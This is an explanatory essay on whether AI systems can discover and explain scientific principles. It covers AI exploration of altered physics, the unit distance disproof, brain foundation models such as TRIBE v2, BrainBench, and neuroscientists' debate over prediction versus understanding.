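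Newer models still struggle when nobody tells them there is anything to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) put 12 models in a simulated room where one law of physics was different and invited them to explore. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly just as often, but never backed up its report well enough to pass.

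Astra's best work looks much like science. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was flipping to the other colour. Astra then knocked two red balls together. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, so swapping was the remaining explanation.

The low scores partly reflect a lack of persistence, since Astra stopped after about 39 of its 100 turns on average. Its success rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue. The marking was also strict, since a report had to give the law's exact conditions and support every claim. Yang and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. The same model did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, where it also had to discover the rules but knew it was playing a game.

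### What a mathematical discovery shows

Some of the strongest evidence that AI systems can find principles comes from mathematics, but the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of result. For example, a program can refute the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime by testing 3, 5, 7 and 9, and this doesn't require understanding why 9 isn't prime.

The unit distance problem is much harder to solve this way. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of *n* points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for large *n* the number stays below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1, such as *n*^1.01. In May 2026, as Zhang recounts, OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had found a construction that disproves the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians helped to verify it. Because the conjecture is about what happens as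 *n* grows without limit, a disproof needs a way to build larger and larger arrangements and an argument that covers all of them, so a single arrangement would not be enough.

A general argument of this kind is what Kitcher meant by unification, and the model could not plausibly have produced it from a table of answers or by blind trial and error. On an ability-based account, the argument is strong evidence that the model had some explanatory understanding of the problem.

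Zhang points out that people had supplied the question and the mathematical framework, so the model didn't have to build a theory from scratch, but most mathematicians usually don't have to either. Poincaré's worry is harder to dismiss, because a valid proof doesn't show whether the system that produced it could identify which step matters or explain why the construction works. If people can follow the proof, they can test this by changing an assumption and asking the model which step fails.

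## AI models of the brain: what they predict and what they explain

Researchers could search for Newton's law inside a network that predicts orbits because they already knew the law. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons and about which brain regions respond to faces or speech, but they have no short set of principles from which they could derive the activity of the visual cortex. They therefore can't compare an AI model of the brain with the correct explanation, and mostly judge it by its predictions.

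According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others have released or begun building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026. Several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach, and the outcome depends on how much prediction can achieve.

### From recordings to predictions

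To build a foundation model of the brain, researchers record brain activity in animals or people as they watch films, listen to sounds or read text. They then train a neural network to predict the recorded activity from the stimulus. They leave some of the stimuli, and sometimes some of the individuals, out of the training and compare the model's predictions for these with the recorded activity.

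The usual score is a correlation, which is 1 when predicted and recorded activity rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same clip. Some researchers therefore divide the correlation by an estimate of what a perfect model would get:

normalised score = correlation achieved ÷ highest correlation possible

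If noise limits even a perfect model to a score of 0.6, a model that scores 0.39 has a normalised score of 0.65 (0.39 divided by 0.6). Squaring the normalised score gives roughly the share of the explainable variation that the model captures, so this model captures only about 42%.

### The visual cortex of a mouse

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice were genetically modified so that their neurons glowed when active, which let a microscope follow thousands at once through a window in the skull. Each mouse watched videos with its head fixed and its feet on a treadmill.

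The network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to work out how the screen looks to the mouse. Another tracks running and pupil size, which vary with how alert the mouse is. Both feed into a large core, which turns the video into 512 visual features. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at one place in the picture.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and then froze it, so they had to fit only the other three parts for each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per new mouse, the median neuron's normalised score passed 0.65 in every one. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. In another mouse, whose brain tissue researchers later mapped in fine detail, the median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions,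 or roughly 34% to 58% of the explainable variation.

Although the model was trained only on natural videos, it could also predict responses to flashing dots, moving noise and drifting stripes. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on the stripes, which is about 30% of the explainable variation. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. For the most selective 11% of neurons, the model's estimate of that angle differed from the measured angle by a median of only 4°.

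The readout's weights also carried information about anatomy, although the training data contained none. A simple classifier given a neuron's weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron was in 68% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32% of the time, against 9%. The model had evidently learned real differences in how these cells respond, but the classifier got the cell type wrong about two times in three, too often to replace examining the cell directly.

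The core transfers between mice because their brains have much in common. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that much of what the brain does depends on patterns of activity across many neurons, and that these patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing. A network that has learned the patterns from eight mice only has to learn how a ninth mouse's neurons contribute to them.

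### TRIBE v2 and the human brain

Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts activity across the whole human brain as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow. These changes lag several seconds behind the firing of neurons, and each point in a scan covers a very large number of neurons, so the data are much less detailed than the mouse data.

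d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe their model of brain activity in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. Three existing AI models first process the stimulus, one for video, one for sound and one for words. The team left these unchanged and trained a transformer to combine their internal activity over stretches of 100 seconds. The combined system predicts brain activity for each second at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 points deeper inside.

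The dataset contains about 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people, but the main training used only 25 of them. Those 25 spent many hours in the scanner doing things like watching the sitcom *Friends* or listening to podcasts. The researchers tested the model on the other 695 people. When they adapted it to a new person using up to an hour of that person's scans, it scored two to four times as high as a simpler model trained on that person alone.

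d'Ascoli and colleagues use plain correlations, which don't show how much of the explainable activity TRIBE v2 captures. In the test with the cleanest scans, its predictions for people it had never encountered had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response to a film. Squaring this gives 16% of all the variation, and the share of the *explainable* variation must be higher, since some of the variation is noise. Scores for individuals are lower. An earlier version won a 2025 competition among 263 teams with a mean score of 0.21, according to the documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a program that runs the model.

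TRIBE v2 also predicted the group's average better than most individual people's scans did, by about a factor of two in the cleanest data. The comparison favors the model because each person's scan contains noise and personal quirks, which a prediction of the average can leave out.

Researchers can run experiments on the model in place of people. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it pictures shown for one second in every eight, the predicted response peaked five seconds after each picture, as real responses do in a scanner. For faces, places, bodies and written words, the model predicted activity in the region that neuroscientists associate with each. The predicted response was more concentrated on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words. The model had not been trained on experiments of this kind, so these results are good evidence that it generalises. But neuroscientists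 already knew the results. A prediction that surprised them and was then confirmed in a scanner would be stronger evidence that they can learn something from the model.

Both models cover only brains that are watching or listening. d'Ascoli and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, because TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer even though much of a brain's work is deciding what to do. The model also has no input for touch, smell or balance.

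### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting what neuroscientists will find is a different ability, and a system can have it without processing any brain recordings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this ability with BrainBench, a benchmark built from 200 abstracts of *Journal of Neuroscience* articles published in 2023. Experts altered the results in each abstract, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods unchanged. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one.

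Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the question raised the human score to 66.2%.

The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to a model, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ )

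Here t is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If a model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

A model could have a low perplexity for the real abstract because it had memorised the text. To check for this, the researchers compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Memorised text is typically hard to compress but easy for the model to predict. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. Scientific articles that the researchers knew were in some models' training data didn't show it either, so the check can't rule out that an abstract appeared once in a model's training data. Better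 evidence is that a small model, which the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded everything in the test, also beat the experts.

The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, so they must have been relating the results to the background and methods, not just noticing odd wording in the altered abstracts. This may still fall short of understanding the brain, because a model could do well by learning which results usually follow which methods in published papers. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends more on many weak signals scattered across the literature than on step-by-step deduction, and they expect people to keep supplying the explanations.

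The BrainBench results are now dated, since the models tested included Galactica and Llama 2, from 2022 and 2023. Testing the latest models on the same questions would show little, because abstracts from 2023 are probably in their training data. The scoring method also requires the probability of every token, which Luo and colleagues could calculate because they had access to the models' parameters.

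Later work has concentrated on combining models with people. Experts and models mostly found different questions hard (the correlation was only 0.15), so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A 2025 follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on 100 BrainBench questions written by GPT-4. The researchers chose these over the original 200 because the models' lead over the experts was smaller, which gave human judgement a better chance to help.

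### Good predictions from the wrong source

Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, including regions that process basic features of speech, even though the models have never processed sound. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, attributes this to word length. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the model's information about word length correlates with the auditory cortex's response to those sounds. When Toneva's team removed that information, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The team noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand this part of the brain fairly well. In a region that nobody understands, researchers could easily mistake a similar coincidence for a discovery.

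*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) recounts a 2021 claim that language models' vectors predicted nearly all the explainable brain activity in response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of that success to how the researchers had split their data. Each fMRI measurement resembles the one just before it, so a model can score well by filling in gaps if neighbouring measurements are divided between the training and test data. Most studies also use ordinary stories, in which sentences with different meanings contain different words, so a model can predict brain activity by tracking words alone.

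James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki wrote 108 sentences designed to separate the effects of words from the effects of sentence structure. Two of them were "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. The researchers tested whether pairs of sentences that a model represents as similar also produce similar brain activity. They were most interested in 918 pairs that share much of their vocabulary.

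*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* tests whether three approaches' similarity ratings for pairs of sentences correlate with the similarity of activity in the brain's language regions. A simple model that averages the words in a sentence had a strong negative correlation, meaning that the sentences it rated most alike tended to produce less similar activity. Transformers had a weaker negative correlation. An approach that keeps a separate vector for each role, such as who acts and who receives, had a modest positive correlation.

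The result is good evidence that the match between transformers and brains in earlier studies came partly from vocabulary, but weak evidence about whether chatbots understand who did what to whom. The researchers tested older or specialised models that produce one vector for a whole sentence, such as ERNIE 2.0 and an OpenAI embedding model. The best-performing approach used GPT-4 to label the roles, so GPT-4 could evidently work out who had brought what to whom.

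Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes how Mikhail Genkin and the computational neuroscientist Tatiana Engel studied the problem by fitting flexible models to artificial data, which they had generated from a system whose workings they knew. Some of the models that predicted new data best were the furthest from the true system and had features it lacked.

Engel's interest in this came from a dispute about how the brain makes simple decisions, such as whether dots are moving left or right. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of certain neurons climbs gradually, which looks like evidence accumulating. The average would also climb gradually if, on each trial, a neuron jumped from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a random moment within one second. Halfway through, it would have jumped on half of the trials, so the average would be 30. A model in which the rate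 climbs gradually on each trial would then predict the average perfectly but be wrong about every trial.

Engel and Genkin's remedy was to fit models to separate samples of the data and keep the features the models shared, rather than choose the model that predicted best. They reasoned that real features, unlike noise, recur from sample to sample. The method recovered the correct system from the artificial data. It also produced similar models for each sample of recordings from real brains, and at the time of the article the decision-making neurons seemed to be neither climbing nor jumping. However, the method would not have detected Toneva's problem, because long words have more sounds in every sample.

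### Telling equally good predictors apart

Brain scores usually test prediction in only one direction, from the model to the brain. Suppose a vision model has 1,000 units, and only 100 of them respond to images as neurons in a monkey's brain do. To predict a neuron's response, researchers fit a weighted sum of the units' responses, and they can give the other 900 units weights close to zero. The model then gets an excellent score even though those 900 units don't resemble any neurons in the monkey's brain.

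Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested how well AI models predict the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, and how well those neurons predict the activity of the models' units. The test images were 1,320 pictures of things such as bears, cars and faces against various backgrounds, along with 300 drawings and other stylised versions (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units.

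When the researchers compared one monkey with another, prediction worked equally well in both directions. This suggests that the models contain features the monkeys' brains lack, and that the result isn't simply due to recording too few neurons. The number of independent features in a model also affects the result, so the size of the gap needs careful interpretation. The units that monkeys and models shared predicted behaviour better than the rest, which gives researchers a way to pick out the part of a model worth studying.

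Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, looks for stimuli on which rival models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he gives the example of handwritten digits. People and many quite different models read ordinary digits almost perfectly. If two models each misread 1% of digits, and never the same ones, only 20 digits in every 1,000 would help to choose between them. Kriegeskorte and others therefore use AI to design images that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, so that every image is informative, and then ask people what they see. The model that best matches people's answers is only the best of those tested, though, and may still work quite differently from a brain.

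The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a harder task set by researchers at Harvard. Hundreds of vision models predict neurons' responses about equally well. The researchers had leading models create sets of images intended to drive a chosen neuron in a monkey at 11 different rates, some of them far beyond its usual range, and then showed the monkey the images. Models that had predicted responses about equally well differed in how well their images produced the intended rates. The task is a demanding what-if question, because a model has to work out what the animal would need to see for the neuron to respond in a given way.

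### What would turn a prediction into an explanation

In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick compare today's brain models to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted well but were false. They discuss the mouse model and Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of people it has not encountered better than older theories of decision-making do. But critics found that by picking up regularities in the sequence of choices, it sometimes predicts accurately without any description of the task, which a human participant could hardly do without and still choose sensibly.

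Their first condition for an explanation is that researchers find out how the model computes its predictions. Otherwise, they warn, neuroscience replaces one black box with another of comparable complexity. *Manifolds and Modules* begins this work, and the 2025 paper examines the mouse model's internal activity much as a neuroscientist would examine a brain, to see whether the model's parts have counterparts in the mouse.

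The computation then has to connect with theories of the brain in a way that yields a prediction an experiment could contradict. Serre and Pavlick give an example from language models. Researchers can make a model turn "good" into "bad" by adding a particular vector to its internal activity, and the same vector produces opposites for other words. If brains organise concepts similarly, the difference between brain activity for "good" and for "bad" should resemble the difference for "hot" and "cold", and brain scans could show that it doesn't. Serre and Pavlick think this test would be worthwhile even if the brain turned out to work differently, because neuroscientists would learn something by ruling the idea out.

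They apply the same standard to "digital twins", simulations that would copy the activity of a particular brain. Even if no test could distinguish the simulation's output from the brain's activity, they argue, the simulation would have succeeded only at prediction. This seems right about the simulation on its own, but researchers could run millions of experiments on it, far more than could be done on an animal, and might find a principle that way. There may also be no principle in a form that people can use. The Transmitter cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as their empire and nobody learns anything from it.

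How much these systems already understand depends on what they are meant to understand. On an ability-based account, the mouse model partially understands how a mouse's visual cortex responds to what the mouse sees, since it generalizes to new animals and new kinds of images. TRIBE v2 has a cruder understanding of how human brains respond to films and speech. Both also do well on the causal-history requirement, because they learned from recordings of real brains. The language models that took BrainBench were connected to brains only through what neuroscientists had written. None of this work tests for experience, but the experience requirement matters little when the thing to be understood is a pattern of neural activity.

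Neither brain model comes close to understanding how the cortex produces its responses. Silencing a few hundred neurons in a living mouse would change the behavior of the neurons connected to them. In the mouse model, deleting a few hundred simulated neurons would leave the rest unchanged, because each takes its activity from the core and none affects any other. TRIBE v2 has the same limitation, because its prediction for one region doesn't depend on its prediction for another. On a model-based account, both models represent a brain's inputs and outputs, with some traces of its anatomy, but not the circuit between input and output.

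## Neuroscientists on whether AI will soon understand the brain better than people

People who say that AI will soon understand the brain better than we do may mean any of three things. AI systems might predict brain activity better than any theory people have written. They might contain an explanation of the brain that people lack. Or they might help people understand the brain, whether or not the systems understand it themselves.

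Neuroscientists who seem to disagree about AI often have different possibilities in mind. For example, a program that warns of epileptic seizures an hour ahead might rely on thousands of faint regularities that don't add up to an explanation. It might have learned how seizures start, but in a form that nobody can read from its parameters. Or its warnings might lead a neurologist to a type of cell that everyone had ignored, and from there to the cause.

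The neuroscientists' views come from essays, interviews and one published debate. These are individual statements, so they can't show how common a view is, and none gives a date or a probability for AI understanding the brain better than people do.

### Prediction: AI is already ahead

*Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, by the philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), describes how AI overtook hand-built models of two parts of the brain. One is the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Engineers record its activity, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into movements of a cursor or robotic arm.

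The population vector algorithm, a decoder from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and follows a simple curve:

firing rate = baseline + depth × cos(intended direction − preferred direction)

Suppose four neurons have preferred directions of right, up, left and down, and each has a baseline of 20 spikes per second that rises or falls by up to 10 depending on the intended direction. If a monkey intends to move its arm 30° above rightward, they fire at about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second. The decoder treats each rate as the length of an arrow in the neuron's preferred direction and adds up the arrows. They sum to 17.3 rightward and 10 upward, which gives an angle of 30°.

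Real neurons often don't follow the curve. The decoder also assumes that their preferred directions are evenly spread, which they aren't. If twice as many neurons preferred left and right, the same sum would point only 16° upwards. Researchers nevertheless used the algorithm for nearly three decades. A method from 2006 kept the simple relation between firing and movement but smoothed out noise by adding a continually updated prediction of where the movement was heading. Then a group led by Krishna Shenoy trained a neural network to translate brain activity into movement without assuming anything about what the neurons represent, and it reached targets faster.

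Models of vision developed the same way. Early models added up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's patch of the visual field. They worked fairly well for dots and bars but failed on natural images. A later neural network learned from the retina's responses to white noise, which looks like the "snow" on an untuned television, and then predicted the retina's responses to natural scenes fairly well.

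Judged on prediction alone, AI had passed human theories in these areas by 2020. It is less clear how far the predictions extend. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that small models predict people's behaviour about as well as large ones in the kinds of experiment they were trained on, but that their size limits how well they predict it in other kinds.

### Zador's case for compact theories

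The neuroscientist Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, accepts that AI predicts well but denies that it has learned to explain. His first example is the nerve impulse, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described it with an equation for V, the voltage across the cell's membrane:

C × dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

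The left side is the membrane's capacity to store charge multiplied by the rate at which the voltage changes. I is any current an experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current (how easily it can flow), and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the membrane's gates are open. When the voltage rises a little, m rises quickly, sodium rushes in and the voltage shoots up. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n slowly rises and lets potassium out, bringing the voltage back down.

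The equation, with three others for m, h and n, predicts the shape of the pulse. It also explains the shape, because its terms correspond to processes in the membrane. For example, reducing g₂ shows that a drug that blocks potassium channels would make the pulse last longer.

Zador thinks AI is now separating prediction from explanation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very accurate, but it gives people no theory of folding to reason with. He thinks neuroscience is heading the same way. He writes in The Transmitter that we couldn't understand the brain, "and now we can't understand the model of the ...". One team has already trained a network to search another network, which had learned from brain recordings, for features that people can interpret.

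His explanation is that people have to compress what they learn, because they can hold only a short theory in their heads. One such theory, the ring attractor, models the neurons that track which way an animal's head is pointing as a ring, with a bump of activity that moves around it as the animal turns. A single equation accounts for the neurons' responses and helps explain how animals keep track of their position from their own movements. An AI system can store a vast number of separate regularities, so it doesn't have to find the equation.

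Zador doesn't think the pleasure of understanding justifies paying for it. The two main US science agencies receive over $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, and he doubts that the public pays this for beauty. He expects that most people would be content if AI produced treatments for seizures without any understanding. He values compact principles because they carry over to new cases. He argues that a network that predicts orbits without finding the law of gravity could never send a rocket to the Moon. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and their work later inspired the neural networks used in computer vision. Zador concludes that finding such principles remains "(for now, at least) a human activity".

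Hodgkin and Huxley, however, chose the powers in m³ and n⁴ because they fitted the measurements, and biologists found only later that a potassium channel has four matching parts. A formula chosen for its fit can therefore become an explanation once someone discovers what its terms correspond to, and the same could happen with parts of a neural network. Engel's work on averages called into question another of Zador's examples, the theory that certain neurons gradually accumulate evidence before a decision.

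The orbit experiment is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion, because part of the network's failure came from how the researchers had encoded positions. Zador's argument is strongest against networks trained directly on recordings, which output only more neural activity. It is weaker against language models used to do science, because their conclusions have to be in words, equations or programs that people can examine.

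AI's results since April 2026 suggest that "for now" will be a short time in mathematics. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. In November, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. That proof is hardly compressed, though. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) links to a Smithsonian article whose headline gives its length as 17 million lines.

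AI systems have achieved less in natural science. GPT-6 Astra rarely worked out the one altered law of a simulated room, which is far simpler than a cortex. Mathematicians can check a proof without doing an experiment, whereas a theory of the cortex has to pass tests on living animals. Neither Zador nor Neuroskeptic, writing seven months later, names a compact theory of a brain circuit that an AI system found before people did. On that evidence, his conclusion still holds for neuroscience.

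### The brain may have no short theory

Zador's argument depends on the brain having compact principles to find. The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a reason to doubt this in a 2019 blog post, "The Bitter Lesson". He observed that general methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat clever solutions designed for one problem. He also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urged researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

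The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* applies the bitter lesson to neuroscience. A neuron's activity depends on the situation, a lifetime of learning, chance and many other neurons. Experimenters can't control all these factors, so a result from one carefully controlled task may not hold for another. The essay recommends pooling recordings from many species, brain regions and laboratories, sharing computing resources as astronomers do, and training very large models on the data.

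This claim is about method and doesn't imply that no short theory exists. The essay's stated hope is that larger models will help to "uncover the principles that underlie brain function". Also, the best way to predict something is a poor guide to whether it obeys a simple law. For example, orbits obey a simple law, but the network that predicted them best relied on fitting ellipses.

An essay in The Transmitter leaves the question open. Its author could use Newton's laws to explain to a nephew why pulling in his arms and legs makes him spin faster on a chair, but doubts whether anyone will find an equally short description of how the features inside a brain model relate to behaviour.

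The answer may depend on what a theory of the brain is supposed to explain. A language model's design and training procedure fit in a few pages, while its parameters can fill several hard drives. Similarly, the brain might have short rules for how its connections change with experience, but no short description of what a particular person's connections store. Neuroscientists could then have a compact theory of learning and still need an enormous model to predict what one mouse will do next.

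### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that researchers lose understanding, at least when they use neural networks to represent what a group of neurons computes. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. The population vector algorithm passes this test because people can see, without a computer, that the movement will tilt upwards if the neuron tuned to "up" fires more. The network that replaced it fails because its makers can't say how a change in firing would alter the movement without running the network.

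Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models are easier to follow. Scientists can draw them as wiring diagrams, their assumptions are explicit, their outputs change in proportion to their inputs, and anyone can write down the function they compute. Networks predict better because they can approximate very complicated functions, but they store those functions across a huge number of parameters. She expects the trade-off to last even if researchers get better at interpreting networks, because the older models will still be easier to understand.

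Chirimuuta takes the non-factive view that understanding need not be accurate, so a decoder with false assumptions can still give scientists some understanding of the motor cortex. A factivist could reply that scientists understood the decoding algorithm very well but the motor cortex rather badly. If so, they lost less understanding than Chirimuuta thinks when they switched to a network.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that neural networks are hard to understand but deny a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and understanding. Othello-GPT supports their view, because its internal representation of the board became much easier to read once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", with no change in the network's accuracy. Othello-GPT is tiny, but it shows that some of the difficulty comes from asking the wrong questions about a network.

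Scientists can also keep the simple model and use the accurate one to improve it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* recommends treating a network's accuracy as a benchmark for theories. Suppose a theory of decision-making predicts 60% of people's choices and a network predicts 75%. The theory must be missing some regularity, and the choices that only the network predicts correctly suggest where to look for it. The paper also reports that networks trained on behaviour have rediscovered structures of memory, as well as planning mechanisms with counterparts in the brain. These successes are encouraging, but a mechanism is easier to recognise when somebody has already described it.

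Toneva suggests treating AI models as biologists treat fruit flies, disturbing and changing them to learn about something else. In "brain-tuning", for example, researchers adjust a language model so that its internal representations match brain activity recorded during a natural task. Serre and Pavlick predict in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) that the kind of training behind language models will transform neuroscience if researchers can find out how the models work.

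It may be very difficult for AI to understand the brain better than people do. The Transmitter's *Trading places* uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA to explain why prediction isn't enough. The drug eases symptoms by raising the level of dopamine in the brain, but it can also cause headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. If those patients took a painkiller, the headaches would stop and the prediction would fail, but the patients would still get better, because the dopamine was what helped them.

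To find causes of this kind in a brain or a network, researchers silence some of its neurons and see what changes. In the worst case, the number of combinations they would have to test grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets to silence, while 300, about as many as a roundworm has, give roughly 10⁹⁰, far too many to test. Real circuits may be much easier to study than the worst case, since evolution and training both tend to produce parts that do recognisable jobs. These methods can also mislead researchers, because silencing some neurons may change a behaviour for which others are mainly responsible.

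### Brunton, Mineault and the body

*The Journal of Neuroscience* also published a debate on 11 November 2026 about whether AI models will help people understand the brain. According to The Transmitter, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. They planned to continue the discussion four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

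Brunton argues in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that it is a mistake to study the brain apart from the body, because brains evolved together with bodies, receive information only through them and can affect the world only by moving them.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* develops the same argument. One of its examples is a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Its flexible body and the swirling water produce the movement without a brain's control. A neural network could learn to make a simulated fish swim, and even match the path of a real one, by sending commands that a living fish never needs. The essay also objects to models in which information flows only from the senses inwards. Most inputs to the main relay between the eye and the visual cortex do not come from the eye, and many come from the cortex itself.

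Wang and colleagues' mouse model takes some account of the body. But a real mouse that turns towards a movement changes what it sees next, and a model that receives a finished video can't represent this loop. The omission matters little for predicting how the cortex of a mouse with its head fixed responds to a film, but a great deal for explaining how an animal walks on uneven ground. Circuits in an insect's nerve cord can produce the rhythm of walking by themselves, but they have to adjust it whenever a leg slips, so a model without legs would leave out part of the explanation.

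The fruit fly is probably the best animal for testing this, because researchers now have a wiring diagram of its brain and nerve cord and can connect a simulation of them to a simulated body. For larger animals, researchers have to decide what to leave out. *Breaking the jar* raises the question of how urgent it is to join a model of the bladder to a model of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Even if Brunton is right, an AI system would need to represent the animal's body to understand its brain, but it wouldn't need a body of its own.

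Mineault credits AI with helping to give neuroscientists better tools and models. His *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (August 2026) reviews a collection of predictions that neuroscientists published in 2014. He found that projects to build new tools had succeeded, while turning discoveries into treatments was still hard. He also concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology", which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI and the brain in either direction.

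### What neuroscientists would accept as understanding

Whether AI will overtake people also depends on what counts as understanding the brain. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), 12 neuroscientists discussed whether people will ever understand the brain and how they would know if they had. Several of their answers describe a standard that could apply to a machine, though the question wasn't about AI.

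| Neuroscientist | What would count as understanding | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Arjun Bharioke | Making a good guess about what a neuron will do from its circuit's connections and activity | Ability-based |
| Peter Dayan | A description good enough for the question at hand, such as how to design mostly effective treatments | Ability-based |
| Ehud Ahissar | Practical understanding, gained partly by building things and seeing whether they work | Ability-based |
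| Dileep George | Building a system as flexible as a person, then matching it in detail to the brain's circuits | Both |
| Botond Roska | Knowing what circuits do cell by cell, and then the cells, genes and proteins and how they interact | Model-based |

Dayan's standard is the easiest for an AI system to meet, and a system could meet it for some questions without containing anything a person would recognise as a theory. Bharioke's is harder. The mouse model predicts what many neurons will do, but it does so from a video, not from the neurons' connections to one another. Bharioke also says a replica of the brain would not be enough. Stanford is now planning something close to a replica. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on them, and reports doubts about whether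 the plan is feasible or would be useful.

George said in 2025 that AI was far from matching people's flexibility and their ability to learn from little data. The results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened that point, at least for unfamiliar games. But people still learn language from much less data than AI systems do, as a contributor to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) notes.

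Most of the 12 doubted that anyone will ever understand the brain completely. Dayan put the chance of an account with nothing left out at "essentially zero". Mark Walton suspected that neuroscience may never explain much about how great novels come about. AI could still come to understand the brain better than people do, since that requires much less than complete understanding.

It is also unclear whether AI has to understand the brain better than any one person or better than neuroscientists as a group. Emily Murphy, a law professor on the panel, doubted that any one person could understand something as complex as the brain. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects neuroscientists to know vastly more as a group but doubts that any one of them will understand the brain much better in 2050, or even in 2118, unless human and artificial intelligence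 merge. If they are right, an AI system could surpass every individual neuroscientist just by combining what thousands of them have found, but it would have to make its own discoveries to surpass the whole field.

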